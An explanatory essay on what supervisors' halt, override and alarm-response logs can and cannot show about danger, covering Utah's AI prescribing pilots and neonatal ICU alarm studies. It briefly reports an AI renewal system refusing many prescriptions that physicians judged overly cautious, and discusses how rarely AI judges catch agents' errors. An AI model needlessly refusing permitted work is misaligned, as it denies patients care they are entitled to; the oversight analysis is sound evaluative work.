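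Suppose supervisors halt in 26 per cent of episodes of condition A and 18 per cent of episodes of condition B. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the formula gives

A: (0.26 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 20 per cent

B: (0.18 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 10 per cent

Condition A is dangerous twice as often as B, but its halt rate is less than one and a half times as high because needless halts add to the halt rate in both conditions. Even a condition that was never dangerous would have a halt rate of 10 per cent. With these values of s and f, the halt rate overstates the share of dangerous episodes when that share is below a half and understates it when the share is above a half.

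Ranking conditions by danger takes much less knowledge than measuring the danger in each one. If s and f are the same in every condition and s is larger than f, a condition with a higher halt rate always has a higher share of dangerous episodes. The ranking doesn't require knowing the values of s and f, which explains much of the appeal of using override logs to rank conditions.

Danger is hard to measure when s and f are close, because the formula divides by the difference between them. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. With s at 0.9 and f at 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the halt rate shifts the estimate of p by 1.25 points. With s at 0.3 and f at 0.2, the same error shifts it by 10 points.

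### The argument

Written out in full, the argument from halt rates to danger runs as follows.

1. Supervisors see evidence of danger, so they halt more often in dangerous episodes than in harmless ones.
2. They halt more often as the danger grows.
3. Their hit rate and false-halt rate are the same for every condition.
4. They watched every condition equally.
5. Their halts follow the danger of letting the process run, and not the cost of stopping it.
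6. Therefore, the conditions with the highest halt rates are the most dangerous.

Unequal watching and unequal costs both weaken the argument by making s and f differ between conditions, but they are worth listing separately because they have different remedies.

**Supervisors see evidence of danger.** Some dangers give no sign until it is too late. If someone has loaded a pump with the wrong drug, the pump runs normally and its display looks right. For such a danger, the hit rate s equals the false-halt rate f, and the halt rate stays at f however common the danger is. The premise is still modest, because it requires only that s be higher than f. The nurses in Bonafide and colleagues' second study, who reached 50 actionable alarms in under a minute on average, plainly had some evidence of danger. But supervisors can have such evidence in general and still lack it in a particular condition.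 An override log can reveal only the dangers that supervisors can see, so a low halt rate may mean either that a condition is safe or that its dangers are invisible.

**They halt more often as the danger grows.** People sometimes recognise a danger and follow the machine anyway. Some trainee radiologists, for example, classified an image correctly but then changed the patient's management to match the AI's wrong estimate. The most serious episodes may also require something other than a halt. A nurse whose patient collapses while on noradrenaline will call for help and probably leave the pump running. A defender can reply that the argument needs only a tendency across conditions, and that such exceptions weaken the tendency but don't reverse it unless they cluster in the most dangerous conditions.

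This premise also conflicts with the claim that s is constant. If supervisors respond more to graver dangers, conditions with graver dangers have higher hit rates. Suppose 10 per cent of episodes are dangerous in each of two conditions and f is 0.1 in both, but the dangers are severe and obvious in one (s = 0.95) and mild in the other (s = 0.6). The halt rates are 18.5 and 15 per cent. These rates are misleading as estimates of how often danger occurs, since the true shares are equal, but they rank the conditions correctly by expected harm, because the condition with the higher rate has the worse consequences. The conflict matters little if the graver dangers are also easier to see.

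**The hit rate and false-halt rate are the same for every condition.** A good supervisor will deliberately break this premise, because the best criterion depends on how common danger is, and she should halt more readily in a condition she knows to be dangerous. The table shows a supervisor with a d′ of 2 who always uses the best criterion, when a missed danger is 19 times as bad as a needless halt. The last column applies the formula with her s and f from the middle row in every condition.

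| Episodes that are dangerous | s | f | Halt rate | Estimate with fixed s and f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 70% | 7% | 8% | below zero |
| 10% | 92% | 27% | 33% | 10% |
| 20% | 96% | 41% | 52% | 40% |

The estimates are badly wrong but the ranking is correct, because a supervisor who adjusts in this way exaggerates the differences between conditions without changing their order. This is a fair answer to the objection as far as ranking is concerned.

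The answer assumes that her beliefs about the conditions are true. Suppose she believes a condition is dangerous 20 per cent of the time when the real figure is 2 per cent. She will halt in 42 per cent of its episodes, more often than in a condition that really is dangerous 10 per cent of the time. Anyone who then consulted the log would find the condition near the top of the list and take this as confirmation of its reputation, even though the supervisor's mistaken belief put it there.

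Even researchers who use a single AI judge, which has no moods or reputation to protect, treat constant error rates as an assumption. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to count how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The sample used to estimate the classifier's error rates contained no pairs of human reviewers, and the paper calls the transfer to such pairs "a plausible but untested assumption". Using a ward's log requires a stronger assumption, because the log combines many supervisors and conditions.

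**Supervisors watched every condition equally.** Supervisors don't halt processes they aren't watching. For example, two identical infusions, one beside the nurses' station and the other in a side room, might each be dangerous in 10 per cent of episodes. The nurse watches 90 per cent of the episodes by the station and 40 per cent of those in the side room, and her s is 0.9 and her f is 0.1 while she is watching. The logged halt rates will be 16 and 7 per cent. If the hospital records where nurses are, an analyst can divide the halts by the number of episodes watched, which gives 18 per cent for both.

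That correction fails if nurses are more likely to watch dangerous episodes than safe ones. Suppose 10 of 100 episodes in the side room are dangerous, and the nurse watches 40 of the 100, including 8 of the dangerous ones. She will halt in about 26 per cent of the episodes she watches, and the formula will give 20 per cent as the share of dangerous episodes, twice the true figure. The overestimate grows as nurses get better at choosing the dangerous episodes to watch.

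The argument assumes that halt rates depend only on danger, but a supervisor's threshold for halting also depends on how much harm stopping does. If a needless halt does five times as much harm as in the table above, the same supervisor will halt 14 per cent of episodes, rather than 33 per cent, in a condition where 10 per cent of episodes are dangerous. This distortion is probably not random, because the treatments that are most harmful to interrupt, such as noradrenaline, tend to be the ones that keep the sickest patients alive. Halt rates may therefore be lowest in some of the most dangerous conditions.

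One remedy is to compare only conditions in which stopping would do about the same harm, such as different alarms on pumps that deliver the same drug. Another is to count milder responses, such as pausing the process or checking the patient, which a supervisor can choose even when a full stop would do harm. The first narrows the ranking, and the second makes the data harder to collect.

### A ranking that reverses

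Conditions A and B, with halt rates of 26 and 18 per cent, came out as dangerous in 20 and 10 per cent of episodes when s was 0.9 and f was 0.1 for both. Now suppose that the alarm in condition A is startling, so staff halt needlessly in 22 per cent of harmless episodes instead of 10. And suppose that the danger in condition B is hard to recognise, so staff catch only half of it. The halt rates are exactly the same as before:

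| Per 1,000 episodes | Condition A | Condition B |
|---|---|---|
| **Halts in the log** | 260 | 180 |
| **Same s and f: dangerous episodes** | 200 | 100 |
| **Same s and f: right halts + needless halts** | 180 + 80 | 90 + 90 |
| **Different s and f: dangerous episodes** | 59 | 200 |
| **Different s and f: right halts + needless halts** | 53 + 207 | 100 + 80 |

On the second set of values, about 6 per cent of A's episodes and 20 per cent of B's are dangerous, so the ranking reverses. Both sets of values fit the log perfectly. The log supplies two halt rates, while the formula has six unknowns (s, f and p for each condition), so the shares of dangerous episodes are not identifiable. A log ten times as long would measure the halt rates more precisely, but the shares would still not be identifiable.

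These values aren't extreme. The two equally skilled supervisors described earlier had false-halt rates of 31 and 7 per cent, a wider gap than the one between A and B. A much smaller change would undo the ranking. If A's false-halt rate were 19 per cent and everything else stayed as in the first account, the two conditions would be equally dangerous.

Knowing s and f roughly narrows the possibilities, but often not by enough. Suppose we are confident that s lies between 0.5 and 0.95 in both conditions and f between 0.05 and 0.22. The share of dangerous episodes could then be anywhere from about 5 to 47 per cent for A and from 0 to 29 per cent for B. These ranges overlap, so either condition could have the larger share of dangerous episodes.

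### Dismissal rates as false-alert rates

The same algebra applies to dismissals. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, first published in 2012 and posted online again in 2026, compares its alerts with drug-safety alerts by assuming, as the first section noted, that dismissal rates closely approximate false-alert rates. Let p now be the share of alerts that are true, s the share of true alerts that clinicians accept, and f the share of false alerts that they accept. Then

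dismissal rate = (1 − s) × p + (1 − f) × (1 − p)

The share of false alerts is 1 − p. The two are equal only if

(1 − s) × p = f × (1 − p)

For an exact match, the number of true alerts clinicians dismiss must equal the number of false alerts they accept. This happens if they make no mistakes or if their mistakes cancel out. For an approximate match, either clinicians must recognise true and false alerts almost perfectly and act on what they recognise, or the two numbers must be close.

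Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested an AI judge that checks whether the items an AI system recommends exist in a catalogue. The judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, and these 24 errors shifted the measured rate by only 4 percentage points. But a tired clinician who dismisses nearly everything makes errors mostly in one direction, so we have no reason to expect errors to cancel on a busy ward.

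The assumption affects the comparison in *Outlier detection*. Published dismissal rates run from 49 to 96 per cent, so if the dismissed alerts are exactly the false ones, between 4 and 51 per cent of drug-safety alerts are true. The outlier system's 25 to 66 per cent compares well with that. But if clinicians accept 60 per cent of true alerts and 2 per cent of false ones, a dismissal rate of 96 per cent means that about 3 per cent of alerts are true, while a rate of 49 per cent means that 84 per cent are, a higher share than for the outlier system's strongest alerts.

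The comparison also requires the two groups of clinicians to mean the same thing by a good alert. By majority vote, the physicians who assessed the outlier system found 121 of the 222 alerts useful but would have acted on only 114. On a ward, the useful alerts that most reviewers would not have acted on would probably have been recorded as dismissals. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* adds another case, the known exception, in which the clinician knows the rule and has a reason to depart from it for this patient. It recommends recording the reasons for overrides and what happened to patients afterwards.

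### Checking a random sample of episodes

Researchers can estimate s and f by drawing a random sample of episodes from each condition and asking experts which ones were dangerous. The sample has to include episodes in which nobody halted, because an expert who reviewed only halts could barely tell the two accounts apart. In condition B, danger is twice as common on the second account as on the first, but the share of halts that were right is only slightly higher, at 56 per cent compared with 50 per cent.

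The two accounts differ over the 820 episodes that staff let run. On the first account, 10 of them were dangerous, and on the second, 100 were. If experts checked a random sample of 100 of these episodes, they would expect to find about 1 dangerous episode on the first account and about 12 on the second.

Once experts have checked a random sample, they can estimate the share of dangerous episodes from the sample alone. The log is still useful, because it makes the estimate more precise. One method, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes for AI judges, takes the share of dangerous episodes in the checked sample and adjusts it for any difference between the sample and the full log:

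estimate = dangerous share in sample + λ × (halt rate in log − halt rate in sample)

The weight λ depends on how closely halts track danger. Suppose experts check 200 episodes of condition A and find that 15 per cent were dangerous. The halt rate was 22 per cent in this sample and 26 per cent in the whole log, so the sample seems to contain slightly too few troubling episodes. A λ of 0.67, which is about right if s is 0.9 and f is 0.1, raises the estimate from 15 to 17.7 per cent. Although the halt log cannot measure danger by itself, a very long log can make the 200 checks about as informative as 430 checks without it.

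Estimating s and f from the sample and then applying the formula is riskier when the sample is small. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the correction preserved the order of the catalogues where labels were plentiful. For a catalogue of films, only three of the items that people had labelled were missing from the catalogue, so one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from only three cases. Three of the four corrected rates for that catalogue were below zero.

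When danger is rare, the false-halt rate f needs more careful measurement than s. In condition A, where 20 per cent of episodes are dangerous, an error of one percentage point in f shifts the estimate by a full point, while the same error in s shifts it by a quarter of a point. In condition B, an error in f shifts the estimate nine times as much as the same error in s. The harmless episodes needed to measure f are also easier to collect than dangerous ones.

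The margin of error should include the uncertainty in s and f as well as in the halt rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that does this, and a way to divide the expert checks that makes the interval as short as possible. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used simulation. It redrew its set of papers and the classifier's error rates 10,000 times and measured how much the corrected result varied. It redrew whole papers because comments on the same paper resemble each other. Researchers studying a ward would have to redraw whole patients or whole nurses for the same reason.

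The method depends on the sample being random. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which estimates how much of what people see online breaks a platform's rules, the judge's error rates can vary from item to item. If the judge makes more errors on risky or widely seen items, a convenience sample will give the wrong average rates, and the correction will mislead. The checked items must therefore come from the same random design as the items in the main estimate. A hospital that reviewed only its incident reports would make this mistake, because they mostly cover dangers that somebody noticed.

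The experts must also be right, and they must judge without knowing what the supervisor did. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the AI judge's verdict, which pulls people towards agreeing with it. Similarly, a reviewer who reads in the chart that a nurse stopped the pump will be inclined to think there was a reason. Hiding the halt from reviewers is often hard. Even when it is hidden, a timely halt may have prevented the harm that would have proved it right.

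### Several reviewers of the same case

Sometimes no expert can settle whether an episode was dangerous. *Latent-class models* can still estimate the share of dangerous episodes. Several reviewers judge the same cases, and the model treats the true state of each case as hidden and estimates it from the pattern of their agreement.

The simplest version needs at least three reviewers. Their yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns (all yes, all no, only the first says yes, and so on). The shares of these patterns add up to 1, so only seven of them are independent. There are also seven unknowns, the share of dangerous cases and each reviewer's s and f. Two reviewers would give only three independent shares, too few to determine five unknowns.

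The model can separate good reviewers from poor ones because agreement beyond chance has to come from somewhere. If reviewers make their errors independently, then for any two of them, *i* and *j*,

covariance of their answers = p × (1 − p) × (s_i − f_i) × (s_j − f_j)

If one of three reviewers agrees strongly with both of the others, but those two agree only weakly with each other, the first must be the most accurate. The share of cases in which all three say yes then helps to estimate p. The data would look the same if "dangerous" and "harmless" swapped places and every reviewer were usually wrong. Assuming that reviewers do better than chance rules this out.

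The assumption that errors are independent is much more demanding, and it can fail without leaving any sign in the data. Suppose 20 per cent of cases are dangerous, but the record omits the crucial fact in half of the dangerous ones. Three careful reviewers will all miss that half and agree on every case. The model will then estimate that they make no errors and that 10 per cent of cases are dangerous. One alert in *Outlier detection* shows how this could happen. The system recommended continuing heparin, a drug that prevents clotting, for a patient who was going back to surgery because of persistent bleeding. Only the written progress notes mentioned this, and the system could not read them. The reviewers rejected the alert, but three reviewers with only the system's data might well all have approved it.

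That study had three physicians review every alert, which suits a latent-class model, but it used majority votes. A majority vote counts a careless reviewer as much as a careful one and gives no estimate of how often the majority is wrong. Kappa between pairs of physicians on whether an alert was useful ranged from 0.18 to 0.60, so some reviewers were probably more accurate than others. However, each trio saw only 44 or 45 alerts, too few to estimate the model's seven parameters with any precision.

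A supervisor's halt can serve as one of the three judgements, so each episode would need only two reviewers. The reviewers would have to judge without seeing what the supervisor did, preferably from different evidence, such as a video for one and laboratory results for the other.

### From few overrides to safety

People also argue the reverse, that a process must be safe because its supervisors rarely overrule it. Suppose physicians review 100 decisions by an AI system and overrule none. If the true override rate were 3 per cent, a run of 100 decisions without an override would happen about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.97 to the power of 100 is 0.048. So the result rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, an override rate above about 3 per cent. When there are no overrides, this upper limit is generally about 3 divided by the number of cases.

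This is a limit on overrides and not on errors. If reviewers never object needlessly, the override rate is s × p, where p is now the share of decisions that are wrong, so the limit on errors is the limit on overrides divided by s:

| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Highest error rate consistent with no overrides in 100 |
|---|---|
| All | 3% |
| Half | 6% |
| One in five | 15% |

The lower rows are plausible. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and inexperienced ones only about a fifth of the time. The researchers designed the experiment to mislead the radiologists, so reviewers may do better elsewhere, but it would be rash to assume that they catch every error.

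*Catching One in Five* (2026) found a catch rate of about a fifth for an AI judge that checks AI agents as they carry out transactions for customers. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and the paper concludes that a flag rate near zero is uninformative about the true error rate. That is correct when the judge's catch rate in that setting is unknown. If it is known, a run without flags sets a loose upper limit on the error rate, as in the table. The paper also estimates that when such a judge flags one item in ten, between 29 and 56 per cent of items may be defective. It presents this as an order-of-magnitude estimate because it measured the catch rate for types of error, not for individual turns of a conversation.

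An absence of overrides can be a bad sign, because careful reviewers sometimes object to decisions that turn out to be fine. If a reviewer has a 5 per cent chance of objecting to any sound decision, the chance that she raises no objection in 100 of them is about 0.6 per cent. When a log contains no objections, one of the likelier explanations is that the reviewer has stopped reading closely.

### Utah's AI prescribing pilots

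In October 2026 Utah began to let an AI system prescribe acne treatment, under supervision that loosens as the record of agreement with physicians grows. The system, made by the New York company Nolla Health, scores acne from photographs of the patient's face, combines the score with the medical history and chooses from a short list of creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must check each prescription before the AI sends it. The AI then prescribes to another 400 on its own, and a physician reviews its choices weekly. After that, a physician checks at least 10 per cent once a month.

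According to *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the company must meet two conditions before it moves to the next stage. The AI's prescriptions must match the reviewing physician's decisions at least 95 per cent of the time, and the AI must not miss any "hard stop", a case it should pass to a physician at once because the patient does not qualify for the drug.

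The conditions can be assessed before any results are in. Suppose physicians object to none of the first 100 prescriptions. The override rate is below about 3 per cent, and the error rate is below 6 per cent if they catch half the errors. Now suppose they object to five, which the 95 per cent rule allows. If all five objections are right and they catch half the errors, there were about ten errors, five of which reached patients. No objections across all 500 patients would be much stronger evidence, since the error rate would be below about 1.2 per cent on the same assumption.

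The rule about hard stops deals with the more serious mistakes, but it may rest on very few cases. If 5 per cent of patients have a reason for a hard stop (an invented figure), the first 100 patients would include about five such patients. An AI that missed 45 per cent of hard stops would still have a 5 per cent chance of getting all five right. The count also includes only the misses that a physician notices.

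Holland & Knight also report that two physicians review each prescription in the first stage. If each independently catches half the errors, together they catch three-quarters. If both tend to accept the AI's proposals, they will miss many of the same errors, and the second review will add less. A latent-class model, which estimates reviewers' error rates when the correct answers are unknown, also needs a third reviewer. This could be a physician who examines some of the patients without seeing the AI's choice, and who would therefore be less likely to share the others' errors.

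The stages are not directly comparable either. In the first stage, an objection stops a prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, the patient may already be using the cream, so objecting means contacting the patient and changing the treatment. If that makes physicians more reluctant to object, agreement will rise when the second stage begins even if the AI is no better. In the final stage, a monthly check will rarely catch uncommon errors. If there are 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 200 contains an error, and physicians catch half of the errors they see, they would find none in a 10 per cent sample in nearly four months out of five.

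Most errors would probably do little harm, so none of this shows that the pilot is reckless. Nolla's chief executive told reporters that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. A 6 per cent error rate might be tolerable for acne cream but would be unacceptable for blood thinners.

An earlier Utah pilot shows how the treatment of disagreements can affect the result. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and physicians reviewed its work during the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they agreed with 91 per cent of the renewals it recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and in 97 per cent of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. But second physicians reviewed only the disputed cases, so their reviews could only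 remove objections. If they had also reviewed the undisputed 91 per cent and objected to one case in 20, the share of renewals with no objection from anyone would have fallen to about 86 per cent.

Doctronic's AI declined to renew prescriptions in 28 per cent of cases, and the physicians called 31 per cent of those refusals overly cautious. A co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. This may be sensible for each drug. But if reviewers catch most of the needless refusals but miss some of the wrong approvals, a system that learns from their corrections will gradually come to approve too many renewals.

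State officials have been fairly positive. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and that the disagreements generally involved mild risks. Agreement among physicians is a better standard than a fixed percentage because it allows for noise in their judgments. The comparison would still make the AI look better than it is if the physicians saw its recommendation before deciding. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted after about three months that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious incident, but that it was too early for firm conclusions. Carney and Tipton, writing to the board for the American College of Physicians, urged it to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated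 evidence shows they are safe. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

A stricter agreement threshold would not necessarily give better evidence, because raising it makes the outcome depend more on how lenient the reviewers are. The Utah Department of Commerce describes another pilot in which a company called Legion needs more than 98 per cent agreement over its first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent over the next 1,000. If physicians objected needlessly to 2 per cent of sound decisions, a perfect AI would probably fail the second test. A mediocre AI could pass it if its reviewers hardly ever objected.

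Utah could measure the reviewers' catch rate directly by mixing prescriptions with known errors into the real ones they check before issue. If physicians caught 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate would be about 80 per cent, and a run of 100 real prescriptions without an objection would put the AI's error rate below about 4 per cent. The planted errors would have to be as hard to spot as the AI's own, which is difficult to arrange when nobody yet knows the new system's typical mistakes.

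## Bedside alarms: does a nurse's response show which ones matter?

A nurse who leaves another task to go to a patient's room presumably thinks the alarm there could matter. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017) relied on this assumption in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, where they counted a critical alarm as clinically relevant if a nurse entered the room within 90 seconds. If this definition is sound, a hospital could find its most important alarms by recording how soon a nurse enters the room after each one.

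### Ten babies in private rooms

The study took place in an 18-bed neonatal intensive care unit in the Netherlands, where every baby has a private room and each nurse usually looks after two babies. Nurses often can't see their patients from outside the rooms, so the unit sends every critical alarm to the nurses' handheld devices. A critical low-oxygen alarm sounds when a baby's oxygen saturation stays below 80 per cent for ten seconds, and a critical slow-heart alarm sounds as soon as the heart rate drops below 80 beats a minute. Critical ventilator alarms signal high pressure in the airway, a disconnected circuit or a problem with the breathing tube.

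Joshi and colleagues chose ten premature babies who were likely to set off many alarms. A small camera on each monitor photographed the door every five seconds, and a senior nurse on the team examined the images from around the time of each alarm. The babies set off 5,967 critical alarms in 2,369 hours, and the cameras were working for 5,451 of them. For the typical baby, a nurse was already in the room for 34 per cent of alarms. When no nurse was there, one came within 90 seconds for 26 per cent of alarms, after a median of 55 seconds.

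Whether a nurse responded depended heavily on the type of alarm. The table gives the odds of a response, meaning the chance that a nurse came divided by the chance that none did. The last column is calculated from the mix of alarms that Joshi and colleagues report with and without a nurse in the room.

| Alarm | Odds of a response, compared with low oxygen | Median duration, no nurse present | Median response time | Share that sounded with a nurse already present |
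|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low oxygen** | 1 | 10 s | 56 s | 33% |
| **Slow heart rate** | 1.47 | 6 s | 54 s | 25% |
| **Ventilator** | 0.35 | 9 s | 51 s | 60% |

If nurses came to 26 per cent of low-oxygen alarms, these odds would mean they came to about 34 per cent of slow-heart alarms and 11 per cent of ventilator alarms. The odds of a nurse coming also rose by 15 per cent for every extra 20 seconds an alarm lasted.

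### Are ventilator alarms less important?

Nurses could have stayed away from ventilator alarms for several reasons that have little to do with danger. By the 90-second definition, these alarms are still the least relevant of the three, and a hospital that used it to make a unit quieter might remove them first.

Many alarms stop before a nurse could arrive. Three-quarters of the ventilator alarms that sounded with no nurse present lasted 15 seconds or less. This helps to explain why nurses stayed away from most alarms, but not why they stayed away from ventilator alarms in particular. Low-oxygen alarms were about as short, and slow-heart alarms were even shorter but had the highest odds of a response. The model used to estimate these odds also adjusts for duration. A short alarm doesn't prove that the baby was safe, either. Joshi and colleagues note that drops in oxygen often come in clusters,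 and they cite research that links drops of more than a minute to death and disability in very premature babies.

Nurses set off some alarms themselves, for instance when they move the baby or clear the breathing tube. Fernandes, Miles and Lucena (2020), in *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information*, describe an older count by Lawless of 2,176 alarms in a children's intensive care unit. Staff handling caused 26 per cent of them, 68 per cent were false, and only 5 per cent led to a change in treatment. Such handling probably explains why so many ventilator alarms in the Dutch unit sounded with a nurse in the room. It can't directly explain the low odds, which cover only alarms with no nurse present. But nurses who know that ventilator alarms usually come from handling may also discount those that don't.

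Leaving out the alarms with a nurse present has a much larger effect on the ranking. A nurse already at the bedside of a struggling baby can respond at once, but her response doesn't count because she never enters the room. Suppose we instead count every alarm for which a nurse was in the room within 90 seconds, whether she had just arrived or was already there. Using the response rates estimated above, that gives about 64 per cent for ventilator alarms and 50 per cent for each of the other two, which moves ventilator alarms from last place to first. The ranking therefore depends heavily on what we count, and coming first doesn't make ventilator alarms the most important, since many of those nurses had caused the alarm.

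Nurses can also judge an alarm without going to the room. In a survey of 56 nurses on the unit, only 23 per cent said they went to the room immediately. They usually looked at their handheld device, checked the baby's heart and oxygen traces on a screen elsewhere, and took the baby's history into account. Joshi and colleagues suspect that nurses give ventilator alarms little weight unless a monitor alarm sounds as well. That would often be reasonable, because if a breathing tube slips out, the baby's oxygen will soon fall and set off the low-oxygen alarm. But the ventilator alarm would have been the first warning of a serious problem, and judging alarms by nurses' responses would give most of the credit to the later one.

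How quickly nurses respond to an alarm depends partly on how easily they can find out what it means. McFarlane, Doig and colleagues (2018), in *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, tested this with 16 nurses on a simulated ward. A wearable device that made alarm information easier to see cut the median response time to important alarms from 8.1 to 3.3 minutes. The researchers had decided in advance which alarms were important, so better information, rather than greater danger, explains the faster responses.

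A quarter of the nurses who counted as responding arrived in the last 20 seconds of the 90-second limit, so others probably arrived soon after it and counted as not responding. On the children's ward in Philadelphia where the median response took 10.4 minutes, most alarms would have counted as irrelevant under the same limit. Some nurses may also have come for another reason. If nurses enter a room twice an hour for feeds, medicines and checks, one will enter by chance in about 5 per cent of 90-second periods. That would be nearly half of the 11 per cent for ventilator alarms. Researchers could measure these coincidences by counting how often nurses entered when no alarm had sounded.

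The ventilator alarms may have come from very few babies, since at most two of the ten were on invasive ventilation during the study. Responses also varied greatly from baby to baby. When no nurse was in the room, a nurse came within 90 seconds for about 10 per cent of one baby's alarms and 48 per cent of another's.

Joshi and colleagues found that nurses responded more to babies with acute illnesses, such as blood infections, and less to those with chronic lung disease. They infer that nurses prioritize the most vulnerable babies. This is plausible, but one of the acutely ill babies, who had a dangerous bowel disease, was well until the last 12 of 135 monitored hours. Unless most of that baby's alarms came in those 12 hours, nurses cannot have been responding to the disease.

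The study shows that nurses came less often to ventilator alarms that sounded in their absence, and that the length of the alarms does not explain this, but it cannot show which alarms needed a nurse. Suppose 5 per cent of these ventilator alarms and 2 per cent of the low-oxygen alarms needed a nurse, and nurses came to 80 per cent of those alarms in each group. If they also came to 7 per cent of the ventilator alarms that did not need a nurse and 25 per cent of the low-oxygen alarms that did not, the formula in the previous section gives response rates of 11 per cent for ventilator alarms and 26 per cent for low-oxygen alarms. Nurses would then respond to ventilator alarms less than half as often, although those alarms needed a nurse two and a half times as often.

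The unit's database stores both monitor and ventilator alarms, so researchers could look for better evidence. They could check how often an unanswered ventilator alarm came just before a long drop in oxygen, and whether such drops were shorter when a nurse had responded to the alarm.

### A definition that hides mistakes

If relevant alarms are defined as those that a nurse responds to, nurses cannot be wrong. Their hit rate is 100 per cent and their rate of needless responses is zero by definition, so the response rate always equals the share of relevant alarms.

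Other researchers count an alarm as relevant if it led to a decision about diagnosis or treatment. Joshi and colleagues object that this measures whether an alarm is actionable rather than relevant. The distinction is fair, but a definition based on treatment is just as circular. Suppose 1,000 alarms sound with no nurse in the room, and the baby needs help in 50 cases. Nurses come to 260 alarms, including 40 of those 50. They treat these 40 babies and 20 others who would have recovered anyway.

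| An alarm matters if | Alarms counted | Wrongly included | Wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A nurse came** | 260 | 220 | 10 |
| **A nurse gave treatment** | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| **Treatment followed, or should have** | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| **The baby needed help** | 50 | 0 | 0 |

The third definition resembles the one Bonafide and colleagues used in their video studies. Adding "or should have" includes the ten missed cases, provided that reviewers recognise them all, but the 20 unnecessary treatments still count as proof that the alarm mattered. To exclude those treatments, reviewers would have to judge whether each treated baby needed help, preferably without knowing what the nurse did.

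Reviewers can rarely be that independent. In *Reducing False Alarms of Intensive Care Online-Monitoring Systems*, an experienced physician labelled every alarm afterwards, using graphs of the patient's data and videos of the patient and the monitor screens. Such a video can also show how the nurse responded. One remedy would be to pause the video when the alarm sounds and have the reviewer judge the alarm before seeing what happened next.

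*RealICU* (2026), a test of how well AI agents understand intensive care records, relies on physicians' judgements instead of what staff did at the time. At least two of five senior physicians independently labelled each stretch of a patient's stay, and their labels included the actions they would recommend. Their agreement scores ranged from 0.83 to 0.99 across four tasks. But the researchers dropped every stretch on which the physicians disagreed, and drew 80 per cent of the sample from periods when staff were intervening often. Missed dangers are more likely to occur in quiet periods, and hard cases are more likely to cause disagreement, so the test has the fewest labels for the cases where an independent check would be most useful.

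With independent labels, researchers can measure how often a filter silences an alarm it should have kept. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) uses 5,037 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal, which experts had judged true or false. The system keeps an alarm, suppresses it or passes it to a person for review, and the researchers set a statistical limit on how often it suppresses a true one. They could not have set this limit using labels based on nurses' responses, because suppressing a true alarm that nurses had ignored would have counted as correct.

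Patient outcomes can also help show whether an alarm matters. Newswise reports that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco examined true alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, a disturbance of the heartbeat, and found that none was actionable or associated with harm to the patient. The absence of harm is better evidence that an alarm is unimportant than a nurse's inaction alone, though a study would need a very large number of alarms to detect a rare harm.

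An alarm can also be useful without leading to immediate action. The nurses in the Dutch survey rarely responded to yellow alarms, which signal milder changes, but found them useful and wanted to keep them. In *Reduction of Clinical Alarms in the Paediatric Intensive Care Unit*, van de Ruit (2025) interviewed four nurses and a psychologist in Rotterdam and also found that alarms needing no action can serve as early warnings.

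For *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management*, Lu, Kuo and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 nurses in Taiwan. One said that if an alarm rings too often, a nurse might ignore it and adjust the limit, but if it keeps ringing outside the new limit, something may be wrong with the patient. The ignored alarms helped the nurse recognise the one that mattered, but if each alarm were labelled on its own, they would be classed as useless.

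Adjusting alarm limits also changes the response rate. Another nurse in the same study widens the limits for some stable patients, but not for those in critical danger. This prevents many useless alarms, so nurses may answer a larger share of the rest. A stable patient's alarms could then have a higher response rate than a sicker patient's.

### Labelling alarms by the treatment that followed

Expert review is too slow for the number of alarms hospitals produce. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a review of technical solutions, found few attempts to reduce clinically irrelevant alarms, possibly because researchers lacked validated data. Klopfenstein and colleagues reviewed labelling projects that covered an average of about 4,200 alarms each, while their own hospital's intensive care units recorded 13.5 million alarms in under two years.

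Their method, published in 2025, therefore searches the treatment records for a response. A low-oxygen alarm counts as actionable if staff increased the patient's breathing support within 30 minutes or made a relevant drug change within 15 minutes. For heart-rate and blood-pressure alarms, only drug changes count.

Some errors come from how staff keep records. Staff rounded down nearly 60 per cent of recorded drug times to the nearest five minutes. If an alarm sounds at 10:03 and a nurse starts a drug at 10:04, the recorded time may be 10:00. Unless the analysis allows for this, the alarm will seem to have prompted no action. The rules also leave out free-text notes and changes in the patient's position, which staff often record late or not at all.

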